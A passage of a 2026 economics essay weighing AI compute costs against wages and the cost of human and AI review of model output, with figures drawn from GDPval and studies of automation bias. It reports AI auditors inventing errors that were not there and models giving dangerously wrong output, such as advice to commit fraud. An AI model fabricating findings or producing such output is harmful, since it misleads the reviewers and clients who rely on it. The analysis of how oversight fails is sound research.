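METR's evidence comes mostly from software. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) measured costs on 220 of the GDPval tasks, which cover 44 occupations. They ran five models on their own setup and priced each run at published hardware rental rates. This avoids relying on AI companies' own prices, which may be too low to last. Rogelberg cites the finance professor Keith Lee, who says flat subscriptions don't cover the cost of heavy users.

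The most productive of the five models, GLM 5.2, cost $1.92 per task and produced work worth $74.19. To value a piece of work, Zeinali and colleagues multiplied the time that an expert had taken over the same task by the median wage in that occupation. They counted this value only if an AI judge rated the model's output at least as good as the expert's. Failures counted as zero but still added to the cost. Compute therefore came to 2.6% of the pay for the work that the model matched, close to the 3% from METR's tasks. The ratio varied a good deal between occupations:

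| Type of work | Tasks where GLM 5.2 matched or beat the expert | Compute per task | Value per task | Compute as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 80% | $1.56 | $187.72 | 0.8% |
| Management | 79% | $1.58 | $136.53 | 1.2% |
| Law | 60% | $1.58 | $56.97 | 2.8% |
| Business and finance | 57% | $2.17 | $75.74 | 2.9% |
| Healthcare | 28% | $2.31 | $45.81 | 5.0% |
| Sales | 55% | $1.59 | $24.88 | 6.4% |
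| Office support | 38% | $2.73 | $26.91 | 10.1% |

Even in office support, compute would have to become ten times as expensive before it cost as much as the pay it could replace.

Human experts agreed with the AI judge on only 23 of the 32 outputs they reviewed. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the outputs, but it matters less for comparing the price of compute with the value of the work. If half of the credited work were useless, compute would still cost only about 5% of the value of the rest.

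Whether the expert also uses AI makes more difference. Experts with AI took about 23% less time on average than experts working alone, and GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often. Measured against experts with AI, the model's net value is 70% lower, and compute comes to about 8% of the pay for the work it matched. An employer whose staff already use AI therefore has less to gain from replacing them, though compute is still a small cost.

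Zeinali and colleagues leave out the cost of expert review and liability. By their weighting, GLM 5.2 matched or beat the expert on about 58% of tasks, so an employer would have to work out which outputs were worse. Three minutes of reading by a reviewer paid $40 an hour costs about as much as running the model on the average task. Rogelberg reports that the research firm Gartner expects the cost of running a very large model to fall by more than 90% over four years, but a 90% fall would save only $1.73 on GLM 5.2's average task.

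Rogelberg also cites a 2024 MIT study which found that AI was economically viable in only 23% of jobs where vision is a main part of the work. The study concerned the vision systems of its time, so its result doesn't carry over to the general-purpose models that firms now pay for by the token.

### Enough chips for everyone

A low price per task doesn't mean there are enough chips to do every task at once. GLM 5.2 used about 0.15 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip for each hour of expert time it saved. At that rate, saving 2,000 hours a year for each of 100 million workers would take roughly 3.4 million H200s running day and night. They would draw about 1.7 gigawatts, not counting cooling and other overheads. The real requirement would probably be higher, because stronger models need more compute and companies also use chips to train models and to do work that nobody did before.

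Chips were scarce for much of 2026. Anthropic changed its pricing to deal with a spike in demand, according to Axios. In June, Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company was renting a single data centre from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Rogelberg cites figures from late 2025 showing that fees for AI software had risen by 20% to 37% in a year. BCG's *The AI Bill Lands on the CEO’s Desk* (2026) noted that by July AI providers had moved from subscriptions to charging for use.

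Rents for AI chips started falling in November. The Chinese news account SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. That is roughly what large customers pay, so small customers were no longer paying a premium for access to chips. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. H200s were renting for $6.53 an hour, 16% below their peak earlier that month.

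The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were trying to rent out capacity.

Zeinali and colleagues' estimate already uses a scarcity price of about $7.90 an hour for each H200, close to the November peak. Prices can understate a shortage if providers ration use instead of charging more, but rationing is a less likely explanation when servers are going unsold. The fall in rents also makes it possible to see whether employers give AI more work when only compute gets cheaper.

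### Compute and wages in the long run

Compute could still determine wages eventually, since the long-run model in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* ties wages to the cost of the compute that could do the same work. If an hour of bookkeeping takes 0.15 chip-hours and a chip rents for $6.53 an hour, a bookkeeper can earn at most 98 cents an hour for that work. Scarcer compute would raise this ceiling in the model. If other uses of AI pushed the rent up to $200 an hour, the ceiling would be $30.

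Restrepo describes two ways work could move from people to AI. If AI's abilities are the limit, employers hand over each task as soon as AI can do it, and wages in the affected jobs may drop suddenly. If compute is the limit, employers keep people on tasks AI can already do until there is enough compute to make the switch worthwhile. Tasks then move over gradually, starting with those that need the least compute.

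If compute were the limit today, then wherever people still do tasks that AI can do, compute should cost at least as much as the person. That may be true in the few areas where Bain found agents more expensive than offshore workers. But on most of the work that METR and Zeinali et al. tested, compute costs a few percent as much as a person. Where employers still pay people for work that AI does well at that price, the reason must lie outside Restrepo's model, such as the cost of checking the output or reorganising the work around AI.

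## How much of the saving goes on review

A model that costs a few percent of a person's pay to run offers an employer a large saving, but someone then has to review its work and redo whatever isn't good enough. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both steps. They work at OpenAI, which sells the models, but they found only a modest saving. Including review and rework reduced GPT-5's cost advantage over an expert from 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times cheaper.

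### The tasks and the scoring

The full GDPval set has 1,320 tasks covering 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. In one example from *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, a touring band's sound technician has to produce a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor.

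For 220 of the tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues had another expert in the same occupation read the request and the files, then rank two or more pieces of work without knowing which one a person made. They define the win rate as how often the expert prefers the model's work to the human's. Their cost table probably counts ties as well, because its win rate for GPT-5 is 39.0%, and CoinGeek reported that GPT-5 won or drew 38.8% of the time. Counting ties makes sense here, since an employer has no reason to redo work that is as good as an expert's.

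On average, a task took an expert 404 minutes. At the median wage in each occupation, that comes to $361. Reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes, or $86. If the expert tries the model once and does the task by hand when the result falls short,

expected cost = model cost + review + (1 − win rate) × human cost

Running GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, compared with $361 for a human, so the employer stood to save $360 a task before review. Adding $86 for review and about $220 for redoing (61% of $361) brings the cost to $307, and dividing $361 by $307 gives the figure of 1.18. Review takes 24% of the saving and redoing takes 61%, which leaves $54.

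The expert could instead keep asking the model until the work is good enough. With a win rate of 39%, this takes 2.6 attempts on average. Each attempt costs about $87 to produce and review, so the total is $222, all but $2 of it for review. The table shows how many times cheaper than an expert each model was. A figure below 1 means using the model cost more than leaving the task to the expert.

| Model | Win rate | Before review | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
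|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o was by far the cheapest model to run, at about 7 cents a task, but the most expensive once the expert's time was included. The savings in time are smaller than the savings in money. With GPT-5, the expert finished 1.12 times faster after one try and 1.39 times faster with repeated tries, which is the figure Lijo cites. Zeinali and colleagues' experts were about 1.3 times faster with AI.

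The figures for repeated tries may overstate the saving because, like Stakenborg's formula, they are based on the assumption that failures are random. Patwardhan and colleagues mention an error in the opposite direction. An expert would normally tell the model what was wrong, so the second attempt should be better than the first, and reviews should get quicker as the expert gets used to the task.

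### Three thresholds

Compute is such a small part of the total that the result depends mostly on one ratio, the cost of review divided by the cost of doing the task by hand. Here it is 86/361, or 0.24.

With compute left out, AI saves money when

review + (1 − win rate) × human cost < human cost

which simplifies to

win rate > review / human cost

To save money, the model therefore has to match or beat the expert more than 24% of the time. The threshold is the same for repeated tries, where the expected cost is the cost of one review divided by the win rate. GPT-4o's win rate was well below the threshold, and o4-mini's was just above it.

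Redoing costs $361 multiplied by the failure rate. Once the win rate passes 76%, this drops below $86 and review becomes the largest cost.

If someone reviewed everything a model produced, each task would still cost $86 even if the model never failed. The model could therefore be at most 4.2 times cheaper than the expert, however little it cost to run. Only quicker or less frequent review can raise that limit.

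### The same calculation with 2026 models

Win rates have more than doubled since GPT-5. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% for its new model, compared with 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The next table uses the 2025 figures for review and the expert's time, and changes only the win rate. It leaves out compute. The last column shows how many people would be needed to do the work ten experts did before.

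| Model | Win rate | Review | Redoing | Total | Times cheaper than an expert | People needed in place of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $86 | $220 | $306 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | $86 | $118 | $204 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | $86 | $71 | $157 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | $86 | $55 | $141 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| A perfect model | 100% | $86 | $0 | $86 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

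For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, review is now the largest cost. Halving GPT-5.5's failure rate would save another $27 a task, while halving the time spent on review would save $43. With GPT-5, halving the failure rate would have saved $110 a task, more than halving the review time would have.

This assumes that a review still takes 109 minutes. If it now takes less than about 69 minutes, redoing work still costs more than reviewing it for GPT-5.5. Reviewers may well have become faster with practice and because the drafts contain fewer obvious faults, but they may need longer if the remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

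At a win rate of 84.9%, AI with a full review is cheaper than an expert unless the review costs more than about 85% as much as doing the task by hand. On GDPval's averages, reviews would have to take more than three times as long to reach that point. So for this kind of office work, reviewing everything uses up a good part of the saving but seldom all of it. Although review is the largest cost of using AI for these tasks, the time it takes is unlikely to be the whole reason some employers still give them to people.

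Later scores are harder to put into the formula. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) replaced the win rate against professionals with a rating from Artificial Analysis, and the tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis uses AI judges to compare pairs of outputs on the same tasks, then rates the models on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to predict who will win. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human work at 1000 and rated GPT-5.5 at 1531 and Claude Fable 5 at 1818.

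Under the usual Elo formula, those ratings imply that GPT-5.5 beats the human about 96% of the time and Claude Fable 5 about 99%. The figure for GPT-5.5 is well above the 84.9% that OpenAI reported, so the AI judges may be too generous. If the figure for Claude Fable 5 were right, redoing work would cost only about $3 a task. Compute would cost about the same, based on the $3.25 per task that Artificial Analysis measured on a broader mix of tests. The total would be about $93 a task, and the expert costs 3.9 times as much. Even a perfect model that was free to run could save only $6 or $7 more.

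By September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put compute at $3.26 per task for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1. With some of the newest models, compute may cost more than redoing work, but it is less than a tenth of the cost of review. In late November, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 5.5 highest, at 1866. By then it had tied the scale to another AI model instead of to human work, so the rating doesn't show how often the model beats a person.

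### What the review time leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues took the 109 minutes from their graders' software. They counted only the first time a grader saw a given task, so the figure includes reading the request and the reference files. It also includes reading at least one other piece of work, because the graders were making comparisons. A manager who had set the task and had only one draft to read would probably be quicker. But the graders didn't have to put their names to the result, and choosing the better of two reports is easier than making sure one has no mistakes.

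If a review took half as long, AI would save money once its win rate passed 12%, and a perfect model would be 8.4 times cheaper than an expert. With GPT-5.5, the total cost would fall from $141 to about $98, and redoing work would again cost more than reviewing it.

Like Catalini and colleagues' model, the calculation includes the cost of reviewing the AI's work but not the expert's. If every piece of human work needed the same $86 review, including work that a person redoes after the model fails, the human cost would rise to $447. GPT-5 would be 1.24 times cheaper instead of 1.18, GPT-5.5 would be 2.9 times cheaper, and the limit for a perfect model would rise to 5.2. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this cost and assumed the human's work was always acceptable.

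Using the same wage for the task and the review may make AI look cheaper than it is. In many firms, a junior does the work and someone more senior checks it. If the reviewer earns twice as much as the junior, a review costs $172. The model then has to win about 48% of the time to save anything, and even a perfect model would be only 2.1 times cheaper. At that wage, using GPT-5 would have lost money. GPT-5.5 would still be about 1.6 times cheaper, although review would make up three quarters of the cost.

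The averages cover 220 tasks worth from $12.59 to $4,114.20, and a quarter are worth less than $94. An $86 review would use up nearly all the saving on a $94 task, though short tasks are presumably quicker to review. GPT-5 and the other models won most often on tasks that took an expert less than two hours.

GDPval's requests are also more thorough than the instructions employees usually get. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to format the result. Somebody would have to write the full instructions for the model, and the formula leaves out the cost of that time.

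### Failures that matter and failures that don't

Work that loses to an expert's can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look at the work on which GPT-5 had lost. These experts preferred the model's version in about 23% of cases, and in most of the rest they found it acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse. This group included about 3% of all the losses, which they rated as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud would be.

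An employer who only wanted usable work would therefore redo far less of it. If GPT-5 lost 61% of the time and 29% of those losses were unusable, about 18% of its output needed redoing. Each task would then have cost $151, and the expert's cost was 2.4 times that. By that standard, review was already the largest cost in 2025.

Some of the rejections in the original test were also a matter of taste, as two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and a prompt telling it to inspect its pages before submitting them raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. In the cost formula, that gain is worth $18 a task, compared with the 76 cents that GPT-5 cost to run.

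The cost estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes, which GPT-5 made in about 1.8% of tasks, or one in 55. If reviewers missed one in five of these, a catastrophic mistake would reach a client about once in 270 tasks. An average loss of about $15,000 per mistake would then cancel the $54 saving. That figure might be too high for advertising, but it could be far too low for medicine. The 1.8% rate is only a rough guide, because it is based on a small number of cases and a model that is now more than a year old.

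### When skipping the review pays

An employer can also use the model's work without reading it. Suppose each failure that gets through costs the employer a total of L, including the cost of putting it right. A review that catches every failure is worth paying for only when

L > human cost + review / failure rate

A full review is worth its cost only if L is more than about $500 for GPT-5, which failed 61% of the time, and more than about $930 for GPT-5.5, which failed 15.1% of the time. For a model that failed once in a hundred tasks, the figure would be about $9,000. As models improve, mistakes have to be more expensive to justify a full review, because the reviewer spends the same 109 minutes to find fewer of them. Employers who check everything today may therefore have good reason to stop checking, at least for routine work, or to check only a sample. The 4.2-fold limit and the need to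 keep 2.7 people out of ten as reviewers would then no longer apply.

A worker can see even a quick review as a waste of time if a colleague will have to deal with the bad work.

### Cleaning up after colleagues

In August and September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers about "workslop", their name for AI-generated work that looks good but does little to advance a task. Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, told the accountancy publication AB magazine that workslop tends to be too long, hard to read or short of important context. According to *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, 40% of the workers had received workslop from colleagues in the past month, and each instance took them almost two hours to sort out.

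Gizmodo quotes the researchers as writing that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver". In GDPval's calculation, the person who uses the model also reviews and fixes the result, whereas with workslop the sender keeps the time saved and a colleague does the fixing. The Decoder reports that 40% of workslop comes from coworkers, 18% goes from staff to managers, and 16% goes from managers to staff. An employer who asked only the senders how much time AI saved them would greatly overestimate the saving.

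Using survey respondents' salaries and the time they reported, the researchers also estimated a cost of $186 a month, which Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers* describes as an invisible tax. They estimated that a company with 10,000 employees would lose $9 million a year. If every employee lost $186 a month, the total would be $22 million, so the $186 must apply only to the 40% who had received workslop. The average across all staff is about $74 a month.

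That is a small cost next to a salary, and even this figure is doubtful. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. For someone who earns $45 an hour, $186 pays for about four hours, enough to deal with two instances a month. But if two instances are 15.4% of the total, the person receives only 13 pieces of work a month, which seems very low for a desk job. Perhaps most workslop takes a few minutes to deal with, and people remember the worst cases when asked how long it took.

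Respondents also had to judge whether a colleague had used AI, and they may have blamed it for bad work that a person had written. Offices produced useless memos before 2022 too, so the survey would need a comparison with human work to show how much of the lost time is new. BetterUp, which sells coaching, presents its own product as a solution. Because Stanford researchers were involved, the survey is more credible than ordinary marketing, but respondents still estimated the hours from memory. GDPval's review times, which come from software, are better evidence of how long checking takes, though they come from a test, not a working office.

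Two hours at the pay of GDPval's reviewers costs about $95, far less than the $930 that would justify a full review of GPT-5.5's work, although an email that wastes a colleague's morning is a much smaller task than a typical one in GDPval. If the only consequence of bad AI work were cleanup inside the firm, it would usually make sense to send the work without a full review. The case for checking everything depends more on mistakes that reach clients, patients or the public.

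Colleagues do penalize people who send workslop. In the same survey, 53% of respondents said that it annoyed them and 22% that it offended them, and close to half thought the sender less creative and reliable afterwards. An employee who cares about promotion has some reason to read a draft before sending it, even if the employer never checks.

Some firms now decide in advance which work a person will review. OpenAI says its communications team tested an AI agent that handles low-risk speaking requests automatically and passes riskier ones to a person. Its finance team used AI to go through 24,771 tax forms (71,637 pages) and finished two weeks earlier than the year before. At a minute a page, one person would need about 30 working weeks to read them. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the forms its staff checked or how many mistakes they found.

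## How well people and machines catch AI errors

A poor reviewer can cost more than no reviewer. If the reviewer in the hypothetical $100 task caught only two in five mistakes instead of four in five, missed errors would cost $60 instead of $20. Even with half as much work to redo, using AI would cost $111 in total, compared with $107 without review.

### People checking AI work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. People also miss a signal more often the rarer it is and the longer they watch for it, according to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a 2013 study in which even newly trained airport screeners missed rare targets. As models make fewer mistakes, reviewers may therefore become less likely to notice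 each one that remains.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures against tables from company reports. They told participants that the figures came from AI, but had planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions printed on the screen. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors.

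Programmers did worse when nothing pointed to a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

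A recent failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These samples are small, and Beck and colleagues found no similar effect. In their study, people checked just as well after three correct figures as after three wrong ones. Feedback may help more, since the programmers fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions turned out, although practice could explain some of the gain.

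Doctors also miss AI errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that they scored 84.9% when the advice had no errors and 73.3% when the researchers had put errors into three of the six cases. If the other three cases were unaffected, the bad advice lowered scores by about 23 points on each case with errors. Experience helps only partly. In a simulation described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82% to 46%.

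All these experiments were short, and the participants had less at stake than they would at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. But the experiments contained far more errors than a good model makes, so they probably understate how much attention fades over months of nearly perfect output.

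### Green's objection to required oversight

Many governments respond to the risk of algorithmic mistakes by requiring a person to oversee the system. Ben Green (2021), a public policy scholar, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight they require. One practical reason is that overseers have to review many cases on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Green also argued that requiring oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable without correcting it, which creates a false sense of security. When the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

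Some reviewers, however, catch most mistakes. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of a medical model's responses. They identified most of the hallucinations, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. *For the record*, a review of AI-written medical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

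These reviewers were specialists checking the kind of work they do themselves, so their results don't justify relying on hurried officials to oversee AI. But the results count against the view that people can't oversee AI at all. Green's remedy is compatible with both sets of results. It would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and the public would have to review and approve the decision.

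### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

An employer could stop checking a kind of work that a model always got right, but a model's average score doesn't show whether there is any such work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86%.

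If mistakes were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because models tend to fail the same question repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.9% correctly at least once in four tries, so asking it again would have exposed almost none of its mistakes.

But failing one variant was only a weak sign that a model would fail the other three. So an employer whose contracts are similar but never identical can't rely on repeating the question or on the model's success with similar contracts.

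A less accurate model can need less checking if its errors are concentrated in one kind of work. Suppose one model gets 5% of contract summaries wrong, scattered across every kind of contract, and another gets 10% wrong, all of them leases. With the second model, the firm can give the leases to a person and stop checking everything else. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a less extreme case, in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points, but people had to review 39.2% of the work for one and 29.6% for the other to reach the same reliability target.

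Employers can't use the 86% figure to estimate how often AI gets office work wrong, because Kelly and colleagues used only questions that some model had already failed, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. People aren't perfectly consistent either. Four people answered the original question in each group, and all four were right on only 63% of the questions in the final set. Even that figure overstates how well people did, because the researchers had already removed every question that two or more of them got wrong.

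### What a clean sample proves

Instead of reviewing everything, an employer can check a random sample. If a share p of the outputs is wrong, the chance that n checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the employer needs enough clean checks that a model with a 1% error rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

For an error rate below 0.1%, it takes 2,995 checks. A handy approximation is three divided by the error rate.

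Checking 299 tasks costs about $25,700 at the $86 per review estimated from GDPval. That is cheap for a firm with 100,000 similar tasks, which would pay $8.6 million to review them all. A firm with only 300 tasks would have to check about 190 of them, so sampling would save it much less.

A good model can easily fail this test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 299 checks without an error only 22% of the time. If the firm finds one error, it needs 473 checks in total to reach the same conclusion.

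The calculation also assumes that the checker spots every mistake. If checkers catch only 39% of mistakes, as the programmers did, then 299 checks that find no mistakes show only that the error rate is below about 2.5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take roughly 760 such checks. A firm can estimate the share of mistakes its checkers miss by planting some in the sample.

Even a perfect checker can't assess a model whose output it hasn't sampled. Litvak (2026) notes in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* that providers update some models without renaming them, so a firm might need a new sample and not know it.

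Sampling also tends to miss rare disasters. If one task in 100,000 causes a $20 million loss, the average loss is $200 per task. A sample of 299 tasks has a 99.7% chance of missing such a failure, and the firm would need to check about 300,000 tasks without finding one to rule out a failure rate that high.

Errors can also cluster in one type of work. If a model gets every lease wrong and leases are 0.5% of the contracts, its overall error rate is within the 1% limit, but every client with a lease gets a bad summary. A random sample of 299 contracts has a 22% chance of containing no leases at all. Kelly and colleagues found a similar cluster in a group of four variants of a spatial question. Of the 18 models, 15 got one variant wrong, but only about 3% of answers to the other three were wrong. A firm can sample each type of work separately, but it needs 299 clean checks for each type and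 has to know which types matter.

### Tests, proofs and sources

Software can run a test on every output for almost nothing, but a test covers only what its author thought of. All the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had passed a test.

Machine-checked proof is much stronger. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before it, so nobody has to read the whole argument to know it holds. Kelly and colleagues mention a Lean formalization of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Most office tasks can't be checked this way, because a claim such as "this marketing plan is good" isn't precise enough to prove.

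For work based on documents, the model can attach the source passage to each claim. Software can then confirm that the passage exists, and a person can compare the two without reading the whole file. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) recommends such a check for AI auditors as well. In the paper's tests, the model found 50% of the errors planted in single documents but only 2.8% of those planted in large batches. It also reported errors that weren't there, including a "telepathic squirrel" that a simple text search would have shown was in none of the documents.

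Tracing a model's claims to their sources doesn't reveal what the model left out. A contract summary can quote the notice clause accurately but omit a later amendment that changes it.

### Sending only doubtful work to people

Reviewers could use a confidence score to choose which AI outputs to check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contract summaries contain a serious mistake, and a reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes in the summaries they read. A good score might place 45 of the 50 faulty summaries among the 300 it marks as doubtful, while a score no better than chance would place about 15 there. By reading only the 300 marked summaries, the reviewer would catch about 36 mistakes with the good score and 12 with the other.

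| Summaries that a person reads | Mistakes caught | Mistakes that reach clients |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40 | 10 |
| 300 chosen by a good score | 36 | 14 |
| 300 chosen by a useless score | 12 | 38 |

With the good score, reading the other 700 summaries would catch only four more mistakes. At $86 a review, each would cost about $15,000 to catch. Selection also raises the share of summaries with a mistake from 5% to 15% among those that people read, which should help reviewers stay alert.

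Reliable confidence scores are hard to get. The confidence that Ahuja's tools stated was hardly better than chance at identifying errors in financial summaries. In *Humanity's First Exam*, answers to the questions that models failed included doubts or alternatives 7% of the time for OpenAI's models, 14% for Google's and 39% for Anthropic's. People may also trust unflagged output too much. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested clinicians and found less harm overall, but more false negatives, when AI withheld its doubtful advice.

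A firm should therefore test the score on work where it already knows the answers, and keep checking a random sample of the work that passes.

### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

An AI reviewer is far cheaper than a human one. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. GPT-5.5 did best, catching 71 for about 30 cents a paper, and a commercial reviewing tool did worst, catching 30. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports detection rates of up to 82% in astrophysics papers and 84% in machine-learning papers. Three of the strongest systems found only 57% to 73% of the subtle errors.

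Using an AI reviewer still takes human time, because somebody has to read its comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers. Many of the comments that didn't match a planted error may have been correct, but Litvak didn't check. At three minutes a comment, a person would need more than two and a half hours per paper to check them all.

Omissions are especially hard to catch. Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's errors, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the best AI judges caught 25% to 37% of the omissions planted in clinical notes. In an earlier study that the paper cites, physicians working without the source document did about as well.

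An imperfect second checker can be valuable if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who misses 20% of hazards and an AI system that misses 40%. Together they miss 8% if their misses are unrelated.

Two AI systems rarely make unrelated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated. At that rate, if two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, the second would also be wrong in about 62% of the cases the first gets wrong, and would catch only 38% of the first one's mistakes. A majority vote of the three models raised accuracy only to 93.3%. Ten votes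 from smaller models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Switching to another kind of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built to make decisions erred in the same places.

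Litvak got a bigger gain from combining reviewers. All the systems together caught 93 errors, compared with 71 for the best single system. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it, whereas a vote discards findings that only one judge makes. Keeping every finding leaves someone with a longer list to read. Litvak's errors were also planted. A model reviewing another model's work is looking for mistakes that a similar system made on its own, which may be the ones it is most likely to miss.

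AI reviewers may help more by directing a person's attention than by replacing the person. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult advice from ChatGPT, half of it containing planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on the average of three other models, and this group scored 7.6 points higher.

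### Work that doesn't need a person to check every item

The strongest candidates for automation are tasks where a cheap test shows whether the result is right, such as writing a formal proof or preparing accounts that must match bank records. A person must check that the test covers what matters, but can then apply it to any number of outputs.

High-volume work also doesn't need full review when each mistake causes only a small loss, even if no test can settle whether an output is correct. A retailer that uses AI to sort a million product photos can check a sample from each category and pay for the occasional mistake. It needs to check a new sample whenever the model or the type of photos changes.

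Checking facts copied out of documents can be partly automated. Software can trace each figure to its source, and people can read the doubtful ones and a sample of the rest. But the checking would still need someone who understands the definitions that Beck and colleagues' participants had trouble with.

Item-by-item review is hardest to give up where a rare mistake could be ruinous, where each task is unlike the last, or where the danger is that the model left something out. In the supply contract summary, software could check the notice period and price formula against the contract, but a lawyer would still have to read the contract to find out whether the summary had missed a clause the client needed to know about.

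## Software: reviewing code that machines write

Programmers were testing code automatically long before AI could write it, so software is a good test of whether the need to check AI's work limits how far it replaces workers. If it does, AI should take over work fastest on projects with good automatic checks, and reviewers should become scarce on other projects.

### From a draft to a running program

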